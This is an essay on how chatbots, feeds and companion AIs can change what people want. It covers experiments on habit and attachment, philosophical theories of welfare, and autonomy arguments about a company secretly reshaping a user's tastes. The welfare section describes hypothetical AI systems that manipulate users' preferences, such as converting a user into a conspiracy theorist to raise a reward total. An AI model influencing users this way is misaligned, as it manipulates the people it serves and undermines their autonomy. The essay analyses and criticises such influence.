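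A larger stock makes further use more appealing. Suppose Hanna would watch for 30 minutes a day with no habit, and each unit of stock adds 0.05 minutes. A stock of 600 then adds 30 minutes, which brings her to her usual 60. If she gives up the app for three weeks, the stock falls to about 66, and she watches for only 33 minutes on her first day back. But watching rebuilds the stock. The gap between her viewing and her old 60 minutes halves about every two weeks, and after six weeks she is back to 57 minutes a day. In this model, a break can affect viewing for weeks, but the effect always fades if nothing else has changed.

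*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) uses an experiment to estimate a model in which past use builds up a stock of habit. Each unit of this stock adds a fixed amount to the value of another hour of use. The stock can also directly make the user better or worse off, but the experiment couldn't measure this effect. In the model, past use can therefore make someone want the next session more but enjoy the whole activity less.

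### Paying people to use their phones less

The experiment followed 1,933 American adults with Android phones in the spring and summer of 2020. An app recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which averaged 153 minutes a day at the start. For three weeks, the researchers paid a random quarter of them $2.50 for each hour they cut from this time.

While the payments lasted, this group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a 39% reduction. The group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the following three weeks.

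Allcott and colleagues used these figures to estimate how fast the habit fades. Their formula counts in three-week periods and lets new use fade along with the old stock:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = ρ(*s*ₜ + *x*ₜ)

Here *s* is the stock, *x* is use in minutes a day, and ρ is the share of stock and use that carries over to the next period. They estimate that ρ is about 0.30 and that each unit of stock adds about 1.15 minutes of daily use. The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, so in the next period the stock was about 17 lower (0.30 × 56) and use was about 19 minutes lower (1.15 × 17). One period later, the stock was about 11 lower (0.30 × (17 + 19)) and use was about 12 minutes lower.

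The researchers chose the model's two numbers to reproduce the two follow-up results, so the close match doesn't confirm it. If the model is right, the remaining gap shrinks by about a third every three weeks and would be around half a minute six months after the payments. But a gap that stopped shrinking at five minutes would fit the same results, and the study ended too soon to tell which happens.

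Some of the drop in use may also have come from changes participants made to their phones, rather than from a weaker desire for the apps. Someone trying to earn the bonus might have deleted an app or turned off its notifications, then not bothered to undo this when the payments stopped. The experiment recorded minutes of use, which would fall in either case.

The participants predicted fairly accurately how much of the reduction in their use would persist after the payments ended, but they hardly acted on this knowledge of their habits. They learned about the payments three weeks in advance, and cutting back early would have made the later reduction easier. According to the model, people who fully took this into account would have cut their use by about 16 minutes a day before the payments began. The measured reduction in the second half of the waiting period was about 2 minutes a day, too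 small to distinguish from zero.

In a second treatment, the researchers gave a random group an optional tool for setting their own daily limits on each app. 89% set limits that would have restricted their earlier use, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of temptation, meaning that people use the apps more than they would have chosen in advance. Habit increases the effect of temptation, because giving in today strengthens the habit and so increases later use. In their model, removing temptation would reduce use by about 24 minutes a day without habit formation and by 48 minutes, or 31%, with it.

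The effect of the limits shrank slightly over the 12 weeks, but it should have grown if using the apps less reduces the stock. The researchers suggest that people may have lost motivation to keep to their limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. Either explanation could be right, but the mismatch between the model and the result is a reason to trust the measured 22 minutes more than the modelled 48.

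Habit formation alone need not be harmful, since it may reflect learning or investment that benefits the user, according to *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief on the experiment. The brief also notes that short-video feeds have become far more popular since 2020, so the strength of the habit may have changed.

### Four weeks without Facebook

A complete break is a stronger test of habit than a partial reduction. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues had a random group of users deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election. This cut their time on Facebook by about an hour a day. After the four weeks, they used it much less than people who had not deactivated, and the reduction persisted.

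The break also lowered the value people placed on having Facebook. The researchers conclude that standard methods may overstate its benefit to users. These methods typically ask people what access is worth to them, and someone who opens an app every day may answer partly from habit. Daily use may therefore partly produce the preferences that users state or that their behavior reveals.

The lower valuations could mean that the habit had weakened, or that people had learned something about life without Facebook. For example, someone who expected to miss important news might have found that friends told her about it anyway. A weakened habit should recover as people start using Facebook again, as in the model, but someone who has learned that she doesn't need it could go on using it less for years.

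### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

Those experiments took away something people already used. With AI chatbots, researchers have been able to have people use them more and see whether desire grows. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment run with OpenAI in which they asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they liked, and analysed results for 981 people.

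On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". The share choosing a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Almost all of the change came from two of the three groups:

| Conversation topic | Chose AI, first day → last day | Chose a human, first day → last day |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
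| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because people could tick both AI and a human. Choosing AI therefore doesn't mean ranking it above a human, and even in the personal group far more people chose a human than AI at the end. But the fall in the human column shows that some people stopped choosing a human even though they could have ticked both.

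The experiment had no group that went without AI, so something else that happened that month could have caused the overall rise. This is unlikely, because the non-personal group's answers hardly changed over the same period. The topic of people's conversations seems to have mattered much more than daily use of ChatGPT itself.

A more serious problem is that the groups differed before they started. On the first day, 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large if each group had about 330 people. Dropout might explain it, because the analysis includes only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and people who disliked confiding in a chatbot had more reason to quit the personal group. Those who stayed may also have been unusually likely to warm to AI.

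After Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's first answer, the odds of choosing AI on the last day were still about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and more than twice as high in the open-ended group. Differences in starting points are therefore less likely to explain the result, but the adjustment can't correct for unmeasured differences between the people who stayed.

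The last survey also took place on day 28, with no washout period, so the shift might have disappeared within a week. The survey recorded what people said they would choose, and nobody tracked whether participants with a personal problem actually called a friend less often.

People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, as were people who shared more problems. These associations don't show that validation caused the shift, because people who bring more problems to a chatbot give it more feelings to validate.

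### Five minutes with a chatbot or a stranger

Shi and colleagues also ran two short experiments that help explain why such preferences change. Participants recalled an important emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a partner for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The human listeners received the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic, and everyone knew which kind of partner they had.

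Asked afterwards whom they would choose next time, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. It is tempting to conclude that five minutes with a chatbot made people want it much more. But most participants had preferred AI to begin with. The published counts of participants' first choices make it possible to compare both groups with where they started:

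| Partner | Chose AI before | Chose AI after |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |

The group that talked to an AI changed little overall. Most of the gap between the groups arose because people who talked to a stranger became more willing to talk to one again. The comparison is slightly inexact because the first question was about the experience they had just recalled and the second was about a future one. Still, the result reflects the benefits of meeting a person at least as much as the appeal of AI.

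Both groups seem to have expected too little of their partner. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the AI rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher than they had predicted. Those who talked to a stranger found the stranger 1.23 points less judgmental than they had predicted, but no more supportive. People who had wanted a human but got an AI raised their ratings of its support to the level that people who preferred AI had given beforehand.

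This looks like a belief change, in which people learn what an option is like. The same process could explain much of the 28-day result, since people assigned to personal topics found out how ChatGPT responds to a personal problem and those assigned to other topics mostly did not. But growing attachment could produce the same pattern. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving the comparison group one or two good personal conversations with ChatGPT, enough to learn what it offers. If people who had discussed personal topics with it for a month still chose it more often than the comparison group after a break, learning would explain less of the result.

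### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish how much people enjoy an experience ("liking") from how strongly they are drawn to seek or continue it ("wanting"). The two normally rise and fall together, but in some addictions people want something more while enjoying it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in 2,028 UK adults who had signed up to talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks.

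The researchers created five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how much they behaved like a friend. They did this with a steering vector, a list of numbers they added to the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more personal, or subtracted to make it colder and more formal. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and talked about themselves. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one version and to conversations about either emotional topics or UK policy.

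After every conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the AI was. Once a week they rated statements about attachment, including "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which was the main measure of wanting. All ratings in the table are out of 100.

| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold ones | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 points higher on average | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
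| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher on average | Rose by 1.9 points a week overall, and faster with warmer versions |
| Feeling understood by and connected to the AI | 10.3 points higher on average | Fell by 1.7 points a week overall, and faster with warmer versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 points higher at the end | Measured only at the start and end |

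People who talked to a warm AI enjoyed it less over time, relative to people who talked to a cold one, but grew sadder about parting from it. In the habit model, this would happen if past use made the next session more appealing but less enjoyable.

Liking and wanting did separate, but only slightly. Participants' ratings of how engaging the warm versions were fell by only about 3 points over the month. The rest of the narrowing between warm and cold versions came from people gradually finding the cold ones more engaging. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access for good. That could be a sign of attachment, but their feelings about the AI may also have stayed much the same, with the coming loss giving them more reason to be sad.

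Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of individual participants as showing signs of "dependency formation" because their liking fell while their sadness rose. Despite the clinical-sounding name, the main classification depends only on the direction of each trend, so someone whose ratings moved by a point or two could qualify. Comparing the groups is more informative. There was roughly one extra case for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm AI, compared with those who discussed policy with a cold one.

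As a behavioural measure, participants could end the study by spending a few unpaid minutes saying goodbye to the AI or leave immediately, and 44% said goodbye. They had reported much more sadness about parting than those who left. However, goodbyes were not significantly more common with warm versions than with cold ones on average, partly because many people said goodbye to even the coldest version. Some of them may just have been polite.

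To learn whether repetition matters, the researchers gave a separate group of 1,506 people a single session and surveyed them again about a month later. By then, having talked to a warm or cold AI made no detectable difference to their interest in AI companionship. But the people who talked to an AI for four weeks answered on the last day, so the groups differed in both how much and how recently they had used the AI. The effect of four weeks' use might also have faded after a month, but the researchers didn't follow that group long enough to find out.

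The warm versions also changed people's beliefs. People who used them saw their AI as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points out of 100, and were about 5 points more inclined to think AI systems are conscious. Someone might want an AI companion more because she now believes it has feelings, and less if she stopped believing that.

Enjoyment, sadness at parting and interest in future companionship all peaked with the moderately warm version, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that moderate level. Developers often train models on ratings of brief conversations, where the warm versions had their largest advantage. Such ratings would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot after a month, and they wouldn't measure how sad people would be to lose it.

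### After people stop using AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) provides some evidence from an experiment in which randomly chosen participants stopped using AI and were then free to resume. Two weeks later, their perceptions of their AI use were still different. Usage records from 172 of them also suggested lower use than before the break, but the difference was not statistically significant.

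This is weaker evidence of a lasting reduction than the Facebook experiment provides. The sample with usage records was small, so it could have missed a real effect. People's use of general-purpose chatbots may also depend less on habit than their use of social media does. A person who uses AI to write reports at work will still have reports to write after the break, even if she barely missed using it.

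Companion apps may be different, because the relationship is the reason for using them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of the companion service Character.AI and contacted them again about a year later. Of the 439 who answered, 108, or about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots altogether, so even established users can evidently give up a companion. The true share may well be higher, since people who had lost interest in chatbots had less reason to answer. But knowing who quit doesn't show whether their desire faded first, or whether some of them still miss the companion.

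## How theories of welfare judge a change in what people want

If a companion app makes someone want its company more than she did a month ago, whether she is better or worse off depends on what welfare is. Economists usually assume that a person is better off the more she gets what she prefers. Philosophers who hold this view often interpret it strictly. According to *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, a preference is satisfied when what the person wants happens, even if she never finds out and feels nothing.

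This view is attractive because it leaves people to judge their own lives. It runs into trouble when what is being evaluated also changes people's preferences. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016) point out in work on climate policy that a policy that shapes preferences also shapes the standard economists use to judge it.

### One change and three verdicts

Suppose someone has option A, and she values A at 10 and option B at 4. After a recommender shows her B for a few months, she values A at 6 and B at 12, and she now has B.

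| | Value of A | Value of B | Effect of having B instead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old preferences | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| New preferences | 6 | 12 | +6 |

By her old preferences she has lost 6, and by her new ones she has gained 6. We can't conclude that she has gained 2 by going from something worth 10 to something worth 12 unless a point on the new scale is worth the same as a point on the old one. If we halve both new values, to 3 for A and 6 for B, they describe the same choices, but her welfare has now fallen from 10 to 6. Asking her how satisfied she is helps only if she still means the same thing by "seven out of ten".

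The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) discusses several ways to make the two scales comparable. The simplest is the zero–one rule, which gives a person's best option a value of 1 and her worst a value of 0 at each time. If A and B are the only options, she had her best option before and has it now, so she scores 1 both times. But the rule doesn't reflect changes in which someone comes to care more, or less, about everything.

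### Which preferences should count?

One answer is to count only the preferences she has now. This respects the person who has to live with B, but it means any thorough enough change will justify itself. In later work, Pettigrew discusses a version of this problem that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised about nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. If we judge a nudge by whether people approve of it afterwards, a nudge that changes their values may pass only because of that change.

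Later approval also can't settle a choice when the person would regret either option. Pettigrew imagines Cheragh, who could write the novel she has been planning for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and the book would fall short of the new ones, so she would wish she hadn't written it. If she didn't write it, she would keep her present standards, which the novel would have met, and would wish she had written it.

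Counting only the old preferences removes the reward for changing people's minds, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that this approach has other problems. Under this approach, a therapy chatbot would encourage a user's initial unhealthy habits of thought, even if she would have come to question them later. The paper also adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition would push him into poetry, and he would dislike being a poet for as long as he remained one.

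Another option is to judge each moment by the person's preferences at the time. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, so the first one counts as −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one counts as +100. The total is positive from the third showing onwards, so a system maximising it would convert him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either permits objectionable influence or is far too cautious. The most cautious rule allows a system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every preference the person might come to have. In the A and B example, it would forbid the move to B because B is worse by her old preferences. In some of the paper's own examples, the rule permits only inaction. The researchers are still fairly hopeful, because people manage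 to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it. That seems right, though a friend usually isn't helping millions of people at once or profiting from the result.

### Correcting for mistakes

Many economists would count neither the old nor the new preferences as they stand, but the ones she would have without errors. They call the process of finding these "preference laundering". It treats the value that someone's choices reveal as the sum of a true value and a bias that depends on the context:

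*U*(*x*, *f*) = *V*(*x*) + *b*(*x*, *f*)

Here *x* is the option and *f* is the context, such as the order of items on a screen. If she values B at 12 only because the app made a false claim about it, *V*(B) may still be 4, which would leave her worse off. This approach works best for changes in belief, which seem to account for much of the effect of AI persuasion. It helps less if she knows all the facts about A and B and still prefers B.

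*V* may also not exist. Critics such as the economist Robert Sugden argue that psychology gives no reason to believe that a rational self with a complete set of preferences lies beneath the biases. A more modest approach is to ask which preference fits better with the person's other thoughts and feelings. If Hanna regrets her evenings of clips and still plans to learn some history, her old preference for documentaries fits better.

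*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) argues that checking a changed preference against a person's regrets and plans can work for small interventions, such as moving the healthy snacks to the front of a cafeteria, but not for large ones, which change the regrets and plans as well. The paper is about environmental policy, but the distinction matters for feeds too. A week of altered recommendations leaves most of a person's attitudes in place to check against, while someone who has used a feed since childhood may have no relevant attitudes that the feed didn't help to form. The paper proposes treating preferences as imprecise evidence about welfare and combining them with other evidence, which means giving up the idea that welfare is getting what one prefers.

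### Giving weight to past and future selves

Pettigrew himself proposes counting all of a person's preferences over time. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, he describes a person as a collective of selves with different values, whose views a decision should combine. The book combines them using a weighted average.

Let *w* be the weight on the old preferences in the A and B example, and 1 − *w* the weight on the new ones, and assume for the moment that the scales are comparable. Once the change has happened, B is the better thing to give her if

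4*w* + 12(1 − *w*) > 10*w* + 6(1 − *w*)

which is true whenever *w* is less than a half. Whether the change was good for her is a separate question. Without it, she would have kept A and valued it at 10 throughout, so the change was an improvement only if

4*w* + 12(1 − *w*) > 10

and that requires *w* to be less than a quarter. If the old preferences get a weight of 0.4, she should have B now, but she would have been better off if the recommender had left her alone. A company could therefore be right that its users are best served by what they currently want and still have made them worse off. The result does depend on the scales. With the new values halved, no weighting makes the change an improvement.

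Choosing how much weight to give each set of values is the hard part. Pettigrew's character Aneri has to decide between working as a conservation officer, which suits her present values, and joining the police, where she would come to value conformity more. Police work would suit those later values very slightly better than conservation suits her current ones. Giving most weight to the values she will hold for longest would favour whatever influence reaches people youngest and is hardest to undo.

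### When people stop wanting what they can't have

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster uses the fable to ask why anyone should judge a social arrangement by how well it satisfies wants that the arrangement produced. A utilitarian who counts satisfied wants would find no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes, since it doesn't want them, even though it stopped wanting them only because it couldn't reach them. Elster calls preferences formed in this way adaptive. If people's preferences adapted completely, any policy would satisfy them, and the theory would give no guidance.

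According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster's notion of adaptive preferences covers only an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Brehm used the same kind of discomfort to explain why people lower their rating of a product they have rejected. Deliberately changing oneself is different. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness in everything but wishes he cared a little more for frivolity. He could come to do so by spending more time with his friend Gail, who seems to balance the two well. His new taste would satisfy a meta-preference he already had.

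Most changes that a feed might cause aren't adaptive in Elster's sense, because the documentaries are still available. The idea fits better when the choice set shrinks. If a studio closes and Hanna decides that its films were dull anyway, she may still have lost something, even if she is content.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum apply a broader version of the idea to poverty and the position of women. Someone who has never had enough food, schooling or say in her own household may learn to want little and report that she is satisfied. A government that went by her preferences would conclude that she needs little help. Sen and Nussbaum therefore look at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can read, stay healthy or take part in politics.

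Calling a preference adaptive can be disrespectful to the person who has it. A woman who accepts an unequal marriage may have compared it carefully with her real alternatives, and an outsider who dismisses her acceptance as a product of her circumstances gives her even less say over her life. The same goes for telling Hanna that she doesn't really like comedy. This objection applies more strongly to overriding someone's preference than to giving her another option and seeing what she does with it. The Beijing students showed little interest in blocked news sites until Chen and Yang paid them to look. Many then paid to keep their access, without anyone having to decide for them that their earlier indifference didn't count.

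### Judging by pleasure or by objective goods

Hedonists hold that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering. They judge a change in preferences by how having A and having B feel, so they don't need to choose between the old preferences and the new ones. A hedonist can therefore call a change harmful even if the person wants exactly what she gets. In the month-long experiment with AI companions, people grew sadder about parting from the warm versions, while those versions lost some of their advantage in how engaging they were. If that pattern continued, a user could end up wanting her companion more and more, always getting it, and enjoying it less.

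Hedonists would have to approve of some changes that look bad. If a system made someone perfectly happy with an empty life, she would be doing well by their standard. So would Aesop's fox, if it had really stopped minding that it couldn't reach the grapes. People who reject this conclusion often hold an objective-list theory, the view that things like health, knowledge and friendship are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

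An objective-list theorist can distinguish a system that teaches someone to love opera from one that makes her angrier at her neighbours, even if both systems have the same engagement scores. If the people who spent a month discussing personal topics with ChatGPT later saw less of their friends, the theorist would count that as a loss even if they preferred seeing less of them.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) takes a related view. It distinguishes satisfying a preference that an AI system has induced from flourishing, which it ties to commitments that people hold on good information, endorse on reflection and can revise. The paper also grants that economists had a good reason to avoid such judgments, since relying on people's own preferences protects their freedom to disagree about how to live. If welfare is instead judged against a list of what is good for people,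 someone has to write that list, and many lists would give no basis for choosing between documentaries and comedy.

### Preferences people choose

In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) model preferences as something people partly choose. In their model, people adopt worldviews, which then shape how they judge their experiences. Someone considering a new worldview evaluates the life it would lead to by both her current worldview, with weight λ, and the new one, with weight 1 − λ. A lower λ means a more flexible mindset.

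In the A and B example, keeping her old outlook and A is worth 10 to her, and switching to the new outlook and B is worth 4λ + 12(1 − λ). She would make the switch herself if λ were below 0.25. This is the same threshold as before, because the calculation averages the same two judgments of B. Someone with λ = 0.1 values switching at 11.2 and would switch, while someone with λ = 0.5 values it at 8 and would refuse.

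The model predicts what people will choose, but concluding that the choice is good for them takes a further assumption. The model is still useful for distinguishing two cases. A recommender that changes the flexible person's tastes makes a change she would have made anyway, whereas the other person would have refused it. A company would have to ask them before the change to tell them apart, since afterwards both may say they are happy with B.

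### Platforms that users wish did not exist

A product that people willingly use can also make them worse off, even if their tastes never change. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism with more than 1,000 American college students to measure how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They then asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participating students at their university deactivate, including themselves.

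| Average among users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to deactivate alone | $55 | $47 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to deactivate | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to deactivate | 60% | 46% |

TikTok is worth $55 to the average user by the usual measure, but −$24 when compared with a campus where no one has it. The $79 difference is what it costs the average user to be off TikTok while others are on it. Users who wanted to live without the platform most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for still using it. Map apps, which have little social component, kept a positive value even when everyone would lose them.

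People who didn't use the platforms were even more eager to get rid of them. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues report that 83% of those not on TikTok and 56% of those not on Instagram would pay something to have that platform deactivated across campus.

The exact amounts are less certain than the overall pattern. Only about half of the students who began the surveys agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and those who did may have disliked the platforms more than most students. The campus-wide deactivation would go ahead only if two-thirds of a university's students joined, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45%. A simpler question also gave a different result for TikTok, with 33% of users saying they would prefer a world without it.

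Bursztyn and colleagues stress that such a trap can catch fully rational people with good self-control. A student can consistently prefer a campus without TikTok to one with it, and prefer using it to being the only one left out. The platform has taken away her favourite option, so her decision to use it is weak evidence that it has made her better off. Companies can also gain by making life without their product worse. For example, iPhones show messages from Android users in green bubbles, which makes it obvious who doesn't have an iPhone.

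### Duration and reversibility

Studies of how long preference changes last matter for welfare partly because the same lasting change can count as a growing harm or a growing benefit, depending on which preferences are used to judge it. The person who has B instead of A loses 6 every month by her old preferences, so the change is worse the longer it lasts. A longer-lasting change can be better by the preferences she has at the time.

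Suppose the recommender gives her B for three months before her tastes shift. She loses 6 a month while she still prefers A, or 18 in total. After the shift, she gets 12 a month instead of 10. If the two scales are comparable, she gains 2 a month and breaks even after nine months. If the new taste fades after five months, she has lost 8 overall. Researchers couldn't distinguish these cases with a follow-up at one month.

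Her loss also depends on whether A is still available if her old tastes return. If she can still get A, the loss stops at 8; otherwise, she loses 6 a month for as long as she has to make do with B. Pettigrew's Fernando would face a similar risk if he chose to sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to give the money to charity now, but expects that by the time he retires he will prefer to give it to his children.

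Undoing a change doesn't always help the person either. If a company took B away and restored A, she would be 6 worse off by her new preferences. Assessing a change's effect on welfare therefore requires knowing both how hard it is to reverse and whether the person would want to reverse it after living with it.

A short-lived change in preferences can have lasting effects if the person acts on it before it fades. If a chatbot changes a voter's mind the night before an election, she can't take back her vote even if she returns to her earlier opinion by spring.

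## Why autonomy accounts object even when no one is worse off

If a company secretly changed what Hanna enjoys, she might be no worse off by any of these theories of welfare, but many people would still think the company had wronged her.

To see whether they are right, suppose the company behind her app earns more from comedy clips than from documentaries. In January it builds a system to work out which sequence of videos will turn documentary viewers into comedy fans, and uses it on her without telling her. By June she prefers comedy, even when she can choose from the whole catalogue and has a free evening. She is as happy as she was in January and gets what she wants just as often. When a friend asks about her new habits, she says she is glad she has lightened up.

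Whether Hanna's new taste is really her own is a separate question from whether the company treated her wrongly. If the scheme had failed, her tastes would be the same as before, but the company would still have secretly tried to change them.

### Approving of one's own taste

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's influential answer depends on what people want their own desires to be. Hanna has a first-order desire to watch comedy. She may also have a second-order desire, such as wanting to be someone who relaxes in the evening instead of improving herself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), Frankfurt holds that a person acts autonomously when she wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire she acts on. By this standard, an addict who acts on a craving he hates is not autonomous, but Hanna is, because she likes comedy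 and likes being someone who does.

On Frankfurt's view, how Hanna acquired her new taste makes no difference. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes his remark that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt was writing about moral responsibility, and his view allows Hanna to be fully responsible for how she spends her evenings while the company is to blame for its scheme. But his test gives her no reason to regard the new taste as less her own than the old one.

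Frankfurt's test also has the odd result that more thorough manipulation can make a person count as autonomous again. Suppose that in March, halfway through the change, Hanna kept watching clips and wished she didn't. She would then have resembled the unwilling addict. By June the company's feed had changed her second-order desires as well, so she would pass the test again.

Critics of Frankfurt similarly argue that oppression can distort people's judgements about their desires as easily as the desires themselves. Requiring a third level of approval to check the second only raises the same question about the third.

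### How the taste came about

Gerald Dworkin kept Frankfurt's idea of identifying with one's desires but argued in *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981) that the process of identification must itself meet certain procedural constraints. He calls this condition procedural independence. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes his explanation that influences must not make the process "in some way alien to the individual".

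Whether Hanna passes depends on details that Frankfurt could ignore. If the app changed only what makes her laugh, and she then thought clearly about her new evenings and approved of them, she might pass. If it also promoted clips that mock documentary viewers as snobs, the company influenced her approval too, and she would probably fail. It is hard to say which influences make someone's reflection alien to her, since Hanna's parents and teachers also shaped how she thinks about herself. Vice argues that a person can meet both of Dworkin's conditions without being autonomous.

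John Christman's test of autonomy lets the person herself judge the history of her desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the 1991 version, one of two that Christman has formulated. In that version, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her self-reflection must also be uninhibited, minimally rational and free of self-deception.

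Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, asks instead whether a person would feel deeply alienated from a trait if she reflected on it knowing how it came about. He gives the example of a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to the cause only because someone once kidnapped and tortured her. If learning this would make her disavow her devotion, her autonomy is in doubt. But disapproving of the history isn't enough, since someone may think her upbringing was too strict and still accept the person it made her.

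The two versions of the test can give opposite results for Hanna. If she had discovered the scheme in February, while she still loved documentaries, she would probably have deleted the app. That counts as resisting, so by the 1991 test her taste for comedy is not autonomous. In another case, a journalist exposes the scheme in June, and Hanna is furious with the company but still enjoys comedy. To be alienated in Christman's sense, she would have to want to reject the taste and feel constrained by it, as if by an outside force. Anger at the company doesn't meet that standard, so by the later test the taste is her own.

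The 1991 version seems better at identifying what was wrong with the scheme, because it depends on how Hanna would have reacted before the company changed her. The later version is more useful for deciding how to treat her now. It would be strange to tell a woman who knows the whole story and still loves comedy that the taste isn't really hers.

Christman also excludes reflection if distorting factors have rigged its result. His examples include drugs, intimidation and an education that gives people little opportunity to raise questions. Using a feed for five months would hardly count as such a factor, though using one throughout childhood might come closer.

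Even undistorted reflection can be wrong. Christman discusses Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, in which Jude tells himself that he feels only friendly concern for his cousin Sue, though his jealousy makes it obvious that he loves her. Hanna's remark about lightening up could be a similar rationalisation, since people in the choice-blindness experiments readily explained choices they had never made.

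Mele defends the importance of a person's history with a much more extreme case. An exceptionally kind woman has worked hard to become so. One night, someone implants the values of a ruthless killer in her without her consent, and she acts on them the next morning. It is natural to think that she isn't morally responsible for what she does, even though she may fully endorse it.

This is a good counterexample to Frankfurt's claim, but it only partly supports Hanna's complaint. The condition Mele draws from such cases applies to sudden, radical changes in people whose old values ruled out even wanting to act in the new way. Hanna's tastes changed over five months, and she probably already laughed at the occasional sketch in January.

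### Raz's three conditions

Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as part-author of her own life. Penner explains in *Taking Raz Seriously* that this requires the mental capacity for autonomy, enough significant options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation.

Hanna has the mental capacity for autonomy, and she has the same options as before as long as the documentaries remain in the catalogue. But if the company manipulated her, she lacked independence, and her later approval doesn't change that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes Raz's view that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options intact but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". Of the theories considered so far, Raz's gives Hanna the most direct complaint, because it counts the steering itself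 against her autonomy.

She can also have a complaint under the options condition, even if nobody manipulates her. Suppose she has always preferred comedy. Her app drops everything else and its rivals close, so she has nowhere to find documentaries, dramas or news. She still watches what she would have watched anyway, so she has lost nothing she wanted. But Raz would say that she has lost some of her autonomy if the remaining range is too narrow.

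Raz's own example is a man who falls into a pit and can make only trivial choices there. Nobody pushed or tricked him, so coercion and manipulation can't explain why he isn't leading his own life. But he is presumably miserable, which makes it hard to tell whether we are responding to the lack of options or to his misery. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, therefore imagines someone who has no significant alternatives but happens to lead exactly the life she wants. Her life suits her, but she has no control over it. (If Hanna stopped wanting documentaries because she couldn't get them, her preference would also be adaptive, but the loss of options doesn't depend on that.)

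Wall also describes someone who considers several options, chooses the one she thinks best, and then learns that it was the only one available. She got what she would have chosen anyway, but she may well feel that her choice lacked something. Hanna would be in this position if the app still listed documentaries that it could no longer play.

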